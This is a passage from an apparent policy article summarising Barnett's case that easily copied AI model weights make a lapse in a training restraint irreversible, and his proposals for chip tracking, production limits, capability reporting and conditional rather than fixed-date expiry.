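The ratings are his own judgements, but the reasoning behind the last row is strong. Italy could ban nuclear power, reverse the ban and then ban it again, and its reactors would still be in place. By contrast, the files of a leading openly published model take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers routinely make many copies during training, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. The finished model can also run on a few chips, although training it takes thousands.

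A restraint on training such a model could therefore hold for nine years and still fail completely if it lapsed for one. Barnett warns that governments may recognise the point of no return only after they have passed it. He therefore wants them to act now to track chips, limit where companies can make them, and require developers to report what their models can do. Legislators could also avoid accidental gaps by keeping a restraint in force until inspectors confirm that its conditions for ending have been met, instead of setting a fixed expiry date.
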